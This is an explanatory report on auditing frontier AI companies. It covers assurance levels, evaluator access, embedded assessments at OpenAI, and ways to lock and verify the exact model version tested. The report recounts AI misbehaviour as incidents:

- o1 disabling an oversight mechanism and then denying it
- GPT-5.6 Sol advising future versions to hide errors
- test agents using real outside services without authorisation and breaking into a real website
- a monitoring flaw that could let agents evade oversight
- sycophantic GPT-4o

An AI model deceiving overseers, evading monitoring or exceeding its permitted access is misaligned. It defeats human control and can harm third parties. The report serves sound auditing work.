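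Other evidence supports part of the claim. SecureBio, another reviewer, worked with OpenAI to run four biology tests of its own, and the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. This is less reassuring than OpenAI's internal results, where gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but it still puts gpt-oss near a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. The review is good evidence that OpenAI's method improved, but it can't support the whole claim without the thresholds.

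### Four kinds of abstraction error

Reading METR's review as an endorsement of the release would be an abstraction error, mistaking a part for the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways audits of AI companies can go wrong like this.

Portfolio blindness means overlooking a riskier model elsewhere in the company, such as the research version of the flaw-finding model, which staff use every day. Configuration drift happens when the company changes a filter, a tool or a standing instruction after the test, so the finding no longer applies to the system in use. An auditor can also wrongly assume that safe components make a safe whole. The flaw-finding model might refuse to write an attack in one conversation, yet complete it in harmless-looking pieces when a program passes it one small task at a time. An auditor who tests only the public product will also overestimate how safe the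 weights are from theft if the company protects its research servers less well.

An auditor who can't look at more of the company should say plainly how little the conclusion covers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers which errors an audit could have missed. At each higher level, auditors see more of the company and take less on trust.

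| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Protection against deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for weeks or a few months | Use of several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Most of what the company says | Little or none against intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months | Part of the models' inner workings; safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Exposes carelessness and selective reporting, but may miss sophisticated fraud |
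| AAL-3, high | The whole company, for years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Exposes most concealment, but may miss sabotaged monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Tamper-evident records, hardware, surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new evasion | Exposes deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

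Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 changes the evidence for the auditor's conclusion. At AAL-1, the company might tell the auditor that it followed its release procedure, and the auditor would check the documents for obvious conflicts with that claim. At AAL-2, the auditor would read the decision records, interview the people involved, and repeat a sample of the company's tests. The auditor would also confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use, which rules out some configuration drift.

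AAL-3 and AAL-4 address the possibility that the company is lying. A very sceptical outsider could not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high, because a determined company might corrupt the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues modelled AAL-4 partly on arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. They suggest AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

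They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because assessors can already do it. They call it the peak of current practice and give METR's earlier review of a risk report by Anthropic as one of the first examples. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. For the companies closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. Mistakes about those companies' models could do more harm, which justifies a longer audit at $1 million or more. Readers also learn little from an AAL-1 audit about anything except the audited system, and the most advanced companies run many others.

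The main obstacle to the two highest levels is establishing that the evidence is complete. An auditor can examine every document a company provides and still not know what it left out. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small change. To detect a secret training run, the auditor would need a reliable account of how all the company's chips had been used, which is technically difficult to produce. The auditor would also need to monitor the company continuously without exposing its secrets to more people. AAL-4 also depends on tools such as cryptographic attestation (hardware-signed proof of which configuration produced a response), which would have to withstand deliberate attacks.

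In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, in both cases only if significant investment began soon. The forecasters want auditing to expand. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded the institute AVERI to promote frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become a regular auditor. Several co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI companies, so their judgement of METR's work warrants some caution.

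### What a level describes

A level describes the audit, not the safety of the model. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are "very poor". Suppose one company has an AAL-1 audit that found no serious problems, and another has an AAL-2 audit that found careless handling of model weights. A customer who saw only the two labels might choose the second company for its higher level, even though its audit result was worse.

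Their own wording makes this confusion more likely. They say AAL-1 gives some confidence because the auditor found no glaring issues, so the definition of the level assumes a favourable result. All their sample conclusions are favourable too. They defend this by saying that companies can usually fix problems before the auditor publishes, but then readers may never learn how bad the problems were. The separation is also less clear at the top of the scale, because an auditor who watches every training run may stop a dangerous one. An AAL-4 audit could therefore make a company safer as well as describe it.

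A single level also combines things that can vary separately, as the gpt-oss review shows, although the scheme mainly concerns models whose weights stay private. METR received unpublished details of the retraining data but doesn't list access to a working model among the materials it received. The review therefore seems to fall short of AAL-1 on access, even though it examined the method quite closely. The opposite could happen in an embedded assessment like the one OpenAI arranged in 2026, if the assessor knew one system intimately but saw little of the rest of the company.

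Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and offer no evidence yet that two auditors would assign the same level to the same work. Until someone tests that, a report should give a level beside each main conclusion. An auditor could then report moderate assurance that a filter works and limited assurance that staff follow the rules for the unfiltered version.

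## What auditors must be able to see

An auditor who sees very little of a company can't give much assurance about it, however good the tests are. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query-only access, in which the auditor sends a model prompts and reads the answers, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Others have since extended the argument from the model to the way companies develop and use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) links to the 2024 paper and argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the course of the attack supports the conclusion.

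Security specialists often sort access into three levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), defines black-box access as sending queries and observing outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. An auditor deciding what to request needs finer categories, because weights and documents help answer very different questions.

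### Six kinds of access

The six kinds below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain, but having a harder one doesn't remove the need for an easier one. An auditor who has the weights of the flaw-finding model still needs to open an ordinary account to learn what the filters block for customers.

An auditor can use an ordinary public account to check a company's claim that customers can't get working break-in code from its model. The auditor needs no special permission, and a company that doesn't know who is asking can't prepare a special version for the audit. But if no code comes back, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, has learned to refuse, or wrote code that a filter then blocked. Public access also leaves out any model the company keeps for its staff.

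**Interface without safeguards.** If the company switches off the filters for the auditor's account, the auditor can test claims about what the model is able to do. Running the same attacks with the filters on and off also shows how much the filters contribute. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models with some external safeguards disabled. A model trained to refuse may still refuse with the filters off, so a capability test may need a version without that training. Results obtained without safeguards reveal little about the risk from the product customers use, which has its safeguards on.

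**Reasoning traces.** Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often withhold the raw text from users. An auditor who can read it can check claims about how a model came to break a rule, for instance whether it misread an instruction or noted the rule and then looked for a way round it. OpenAI's system card for the earlier model o1 describes a test in which o1 disabled an oversight mechanism and then denied it. Apollo ran the test without access to the chain of thought and had to ask the model to summarise its own reasoning. OpenAI warned that it was unclear whether the summaries were faithful, which is a problem when the model has already given a false denial.

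Raw traces are better evidence than summaries, but they may also omit something that influenced the model. A plan to deceive in a trace is a strong finding, but an auditor who finds none can't conclude that the model had no such plan.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Researchers can search them for patterns that accompany deception or recognition of a test, even when the model's written reasoning mentions neither. Apollo Research names evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why tests on final versions fall short, and access to the model's internals is one possible remedy, though interpreting activations is still uncertain. With the weights, an auditor can also retrain the model, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and so check a claim that its refusals can't be removed cheaply. Neither activations nor weights can show who uses the model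 inside the company, or for what.

**Training checkpoints and data.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. An auditor can compare checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appeared, and the training data and rewards may help explain why. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor who tested only the finished model might miss this.

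Training data also lets an auditor check whether a good test result means what it seems to mean. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research has argued that only this data can reveal whether a company trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. This gives testers access before launch, but tracing a behaviour's origin requires several checkpoints and the data used between them. Even with all of these, an auditor can see only how the company made the model and can't confirm a claim about how staff later used it.

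**Records and staff.** Approval records, monitoring logs, internal code and interviews are the main evidence for the governance dimension. They let an auditor check whether the company's monitors cover every place where a model runs, and how staff respond to an alarm. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise so that it could run periodically without waiting for a product launch. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

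Records can be incomplete, and people remember badly or speak cautiously about their employer. Interviews also can't replace tests of the model, because staff may not know what it can do. They are most useful for finding records that the auditor didn't know to request.

### The case for limiting access

Every kind of access beyond the public interface creates some risk for the developer, and sometimes for other people. A thief could use an auditor's laptop to reach the weights. A draft report could reveal a training method to a competitor. Hurel and colleagues argue that developers restrict access because nobody has mapped these risks well, and that evaluators therefore lack the information they need.

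Their report lists seven categories of security risk:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, for example by training another model to imitate the first
- model manipulation
- jailbreak or safety bypass
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, where access continues after the work has ended

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation separately from their seven risk categories, as something that could result from any of them. Their "Access–Risk Matrix" sets six types of access against the seven categories and gives each combination an indicative severity. The types range from sending queries to seeing the model's internals, its training and evaluation data, and the computing infrastructure. A developer can use the matrix to match protections to the access an auditor needs. For example, an account that expires when the audit ends addresses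 access persistence, but doesn't stop someone from using a stolen password during the audit. Hurel and colleagues sort the protections into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The severity ratings are expert judgements from three online workshops in late 2025, not measured frequencies. The paper as a whole draws on 39 experts, including some from frontier companies, and Google supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models and leaves out access by regulators. Hurel and colleagues say their list of risks isn't exhaustive and expect it to change. The matrix is a reasonable starting point for negotiating access, but it doesn't show how likely a leak is.

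A pilot at OpenAI shows that auditors can produce useful findings under strict security. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

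OpenAI received a 61-page report from this pilot, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. A company has good reason to redact the details of a security flaw, but hiding the fact that it redacted them protects no further secrets.

### Tests that reached outside systems

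On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases from that summer in which two outside testers had asked models to break into simulated computers and the models acted against real systems on the internet. None of the seven headings in the RUSI report mentions this danger.

The UK AI Security Institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity filters to measure its underlying skill. It had also connected the test to the internet so that agents could download tools, as a real attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't cover how they could use the internet. Models from two companies went beyond the test in 19 events. Two of these involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services without authorisation while trying to complete its task. The institute noticed unusual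 data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

The other tester, the security company Irregular, intended to keep its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The name of an invented target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI says the break-in took only a wrong setting and a basic weakness in the site, not a sophisticated escape. Irregular paused the evaluations and informed OpenAI on 29 July.

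Both cases involved access that auditors need for a serious capability test. Keeping the filters on would have made the tests safer but less informative about the models' skill. A better response is to agree in advance on what the model may contact, block everything else, and monitor the connection during the test. The institute's experience also suggests that written limits are not enough on their own, especially if they don't mention the internet.

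OpenAI's post announced a review of testing conditions rather than new rules already in force. The review was to cover these points:

- how to identify higher-risk evaluations and agree their scope
- when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards
- what to require on isolation, passwords and other credentials, and monitoring
- when to stop a test, and whom to notify after an incident

On 22 September OpenAI published its expectations of outside safety assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they cover four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for an unfixed security flaw, but it needs a deadline, or the company could postpone bad news indefinitely.

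### The pledges of September and the agreements of November

By then the debate had moved from testing models to placing outsiders inside companies. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

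| Assessor | Subject | Material from OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Internal models and systems, which Goodfire studies with its own platform | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
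| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only |

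Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within it. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main readers are the people whose models it examines, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

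Apollo has the broadest question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will spend four months investigating "subversion", meaning attempts by models to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. As quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not elicit it.
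3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims need different evidence. To check the first, Apollo has to examine rewards and checkpoints. It can check the second by experimenting on the models directly. One attempt in the logs would disprove the third, but confirming it would require nearly complete records of internal use and a reliable way to search them. The third also depends on the fourth, because a search for subversive reasoning will miss anything the models don't write down. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

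OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

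OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence for a conclusion. It may not do either merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may describe its own working conditions and limits, a right it calls "meta-transparency". This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, because readers can now learn whether Apollo found no problem or couldn't look for one.

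*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the rules for Transluce's six-week pilot, due to start in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may also approach the committee directly. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but the procedure doesn't provide for an arbiter from outside OpenAI's structure.

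Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, even though the Hugging Face attack had made them a matter of public concern. The committee receives the full version. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### The dispute over employee-like access

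Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly withdrawing it.

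OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord. He welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's stronger pledge, which he notes OpenAI didn't mention. The Straits Times reports that companies also fear embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

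"Employee-like" access has no exact meaning, since most employees of a large company can't see everything either. METR offered a better measure in October, when it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions (quoted in Mother Jones). The security argument could justify company laptops, escorts and limits on copying the weights. It is a weaker defence of the rules on conversations, because an employee looking into a suspected failure could normally ask any colleague who knew about it.

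In early December the disagreement extended to Apollo's own assessment. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of failing to provide the promised access. He said the company had interpreted the entire scope as one part of a single model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

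Both accounts may be accurate, because the largest reinforcement learning run is only one part of one model's training. If Apollo sees only that run, it could perhaps say whether the run rewarded subversion, but it couldn't examine the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Whether that happens depends on negotiations that were still open in early December.

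Anthropic embedded outside evaluators before OpenAI did, although TecnoAndroid described OpenAI as apparently the first company to do so. METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October. The remit of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who now include Accenture's, also covers the company's safety commitments, whereas OpenAI's first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

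## Identifying the exact version tested

Even an auditor with an employee's access has to record which system the tests ran on. Without that record, nobody can check for configuration drift a month later. A version lock ties each finding to one recorded configuration. The configuration includes everything that can change the tested behaviour: weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards, settings and serving software. A model's name is not enough, because a company can change any of these and keep the name. One name can also cover two different models at once, as happened with Llama 4.

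### What can change under one name

Most business customers use a frontier model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. The servers add a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer may never see), pass the request through filters, and may route it to one of several models.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes to an AI system into three layers. At the model layer, the company may retrain the weights or quantise them, which means storing the numbers less precisely to save money. At the system layer, it may change the system prompt, filters, tools or routing. The surface layer covers differences between products, such as a chatbot and an API that use different versions under the same name. DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases.

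Providers do not intend every change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 while the API stayed the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents that year in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

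A popular example of silent change comes from a study that compared explicitly different versions of GPT-4, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. The study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023, and Chishti and colleagues cite this drop as happening "without any version change".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), makes it possible to reconstruct which version the name "GPT-4o" referred to on each day.

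| April 2025 | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Up to the 23rd | The earlier version, apart from a small trial of the update |
| 24th–25th | A mixture, as the update spread to all users |
| 26th–27th | The updated version |
| Late on the 27th | The updated version with a new system prompt |
| 28th–29th | A mixture, as OpenAI restored the earlier version |

An auditor who measured flattery on the 23rd could have reported a result that was correct then but wrong for almost every user three days later. Someone who repeated the test on the 28th might have got a third result, because the new system prompt had already reduced the flattery.

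OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and the results generally looked good. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because users in the trial liked it. It did not announce the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A rule requiring companies to disclose important changes might not have led OpenAI to disclose this one, since the company didn't think it was important. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name.

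### When a claim is bound to a system

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a precise account of what goes wrong in such cases. They start with an identifier, such as a model name, and a way of getting from the identifier to a configuration, which they call a resolution. Formally, a resolution is a mapping

r : I → S ∪ {⊥},

where I is the set of identifiers, S is the set of configurations, and ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere. The resolution of an identifier *i* is stable over a context C if *i* leads to the same configuration on every occasion in C. The context might be a period of time, a country, a group of customers, or some combination.

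A claim is bound if its identifier leads to a configuration and stays stable throughout the context where people will use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. Suppose an auditor reports that the flaw-finding model refuses 97 percent of requests for break-in code. The report implies that some configuration refused 97 percent of the time, and that customers who use the model's name reach that configuration. The second part can become false while the first stays true. If another tester then gets 80 percent, nobody can tell whether the auditor made a mistake, the testers used different methods, or the company changed the system.

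Software developers have long had a way to identify an exact version of code. In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions, a branch name moves to the newest version. A tag is supposed to stay on one version, but someone can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it always refers to the same content. Many AI model names work like branch names, although auditors would like each name to always refer to the same model.

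Ristea and Mavroudis require the same configuration in their formal condition but refer to "materially different" configurations when explaining instability. If the configuration must be identical, every claim about a model would stop applying once a graphics driver was updated. If only material changes count, someone has to decide which changes are material, and that may be impossible without rerunning the tests. It makes sense to record as much as possible at the time of the test and wait until something changes to decide whether a finding has expired.

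### Fingerprints from six OpenAI model names

Ristea and Mavroudis then measured how stable some real identifiers are. OpenAI's older API returns a field called "system_fingerprint" with each answer. OpenAI says this field identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six model names, 11,600 for each. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from one American account, with a fixed random seed and the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero. Four of the names included a date, which is supposed to pin the model to one version.

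| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The dated names were only slightly steadier than the undated ones. Still, the fingerprint field does seem to contain real information, because the undated gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which says the undated name pointed to the August version.

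The survey counted fingerprints and didn't compare answers, so these numbers don't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what goes into the fingerprint, and 223 values could come from 223 groups of servers running identical weights. Some evidence suggests that behaviour was steadier than the fingerprints imply. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints (model names at particular API addresses) in 2025 and found no changes in the probabilities behind the answers. One of those endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which had 129 fingerprints in the later survey. This evidence is indirect because the two periods don't overlap.

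The survey is good evidence that an auditor can't use the fingerprint to lock a model version, but weak evidence that OpenAI's dated models change often. The fingerprint field may not last, because OpenAI has deprecated it and left it out of its newer API.

### The configuration manifest

The simplest remedy is a manifest, a written record of the configuration. The invented example below is for the flaw-finding model. The last column shows which details the auditor saw and which the company reported.

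| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | flawfinder-2026-11-20 | API response |
| Weights | SHA-256 hash 9f2c…41ab, 8-bit precision | Auditor computed the hash on the company's server |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text attached | Company's files |
| Filters | Input filter 3.2 and output filter 5.0, both on | Company's deployment log |
| Tools | Command line; no internet connection | Auditor checked |
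| Routing | One model answers every request | Company's statement |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; at most 32,000 tokens of reasoning | Auditor chose them |
| Serving software and chips | Engine 4.1.7; chip type and data centre listed | Company's statement |
| Account | Ordinary paid account, opened in Germany | Auditor opened it |
| Test panel | Version 1.3 | Auditor's files |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 09:00, to 4 December, 17:30 (UTC) | Auditor's log |

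A company could change the system halfway through those three days, so keeping a record for each answer is safer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a signed certificate for each answer from models that run on local devices. It would contain the time in milliseconds, hashes of the question, the answer and the list of weight files, the device's identity, the precision of the weights and the version of the serving software.

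A manifest is reliable only if the company is honest, knows its own systems and records every change. Even an honest company can get it wrong. During the routing error at Anthropic, for example, a manifest based on the intended configuration would have been wrong for the affected requests.

Auditors who have access only to a public chatbot can record little about the version they tested. Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models through the web interface and could note only the visible name and the time. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They thought this suggested a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and identical prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

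### Stored weights and hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore give an auditor the hash of its weights without revealing them. If a dispute arises later, the auditor can hash the file the company produces and check whether the two hashes match.

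Nobody can rebuild a model's weights from their hash, so a later auditor can repeat the tests on a retired model only if someone has kept a copy. A hash is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. A quantised copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically, while the same weights with a new system prompt keep their hash and may behave very differently.

Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest such mechanism in their sample. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the deployment that the hash identifies. Any hash has this weakness, because a company can show the auditor one file and load a different one to serve customers.

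Spot checks partly address that problem. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) adapts an older method for checking outsourced computation, in which the company commits to a record of its work and a verifier rechecks a random sample. Fifty checks would almost certainly catch a company that falsified a tenth of its records, but would have only about a 5 percent chance of catching one that falsified one record in a thousand.

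### Cryptographic attestation

Cryptographic attestation replaces some of the trust in the AI company with trust in the maker of a chip. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works roughly as follows:

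1. The company starts an enclave from a published software image. The hardware measures the software by hashing it and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compare the measurement with the published image.
3. The company sends the weights to the enclave and the auditor sends the tests, both encrypted, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
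4. The enclave hashes the weights and the tests, runs the tests, and signs a statement that links the hashes to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When customers use the model later, an enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

A customer can then check that an answer came from the audited weights without ever seeing them, which a manifest can't provide.

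The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. By these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as 5 times on graphics chips with built-in support.

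They also had to quantise the model to fit it into the enclave, and it scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the more precise version. Their method can prove that one file is a quantised copy of another but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the smaller file is only an approximate guide to the larger one.

Attestation is reliable only if the hardware vendor is honest and its chips are sound. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from a chip's timing or power use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as good as the list of approved software, which has to be up to date. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation gives no protection if the AI company controls the whole attestation system. A signed statement also covers only what the enclave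 measured, so it leaves out any filter or router outside the enclave.

The main obstacle in 2026 is that companies don't offer attested answers to customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon rent out suitable hardware but don't provide attested answers through their main AI services, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents any such option. The paper rates the technique as "near-term" and argues that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two to three years. That seems more plausible for moderately sized models than for the largest, which need many chips at once. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the graphics chips they considered couldn't share one protected environment.

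### Recognising a model by its behaviour

An auditor can also look for changes without the company's help. In behavioural fingerprinting, the auditor sends a set of prompts on the day of the audit, stores the pattern of answers, and later sends the same prompts again. A marked change in the pattern suggests that the system has changed. OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" is different because it is a label supplied by the company.

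Many existing methods solve an easier problem than detecting small changes within a model. Ristea and Mavroudis mention LLMmap, which uses eight prompts to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95 percent accuracy. Its designers wanted it to ignore such small changes, which auditors often need to detect.

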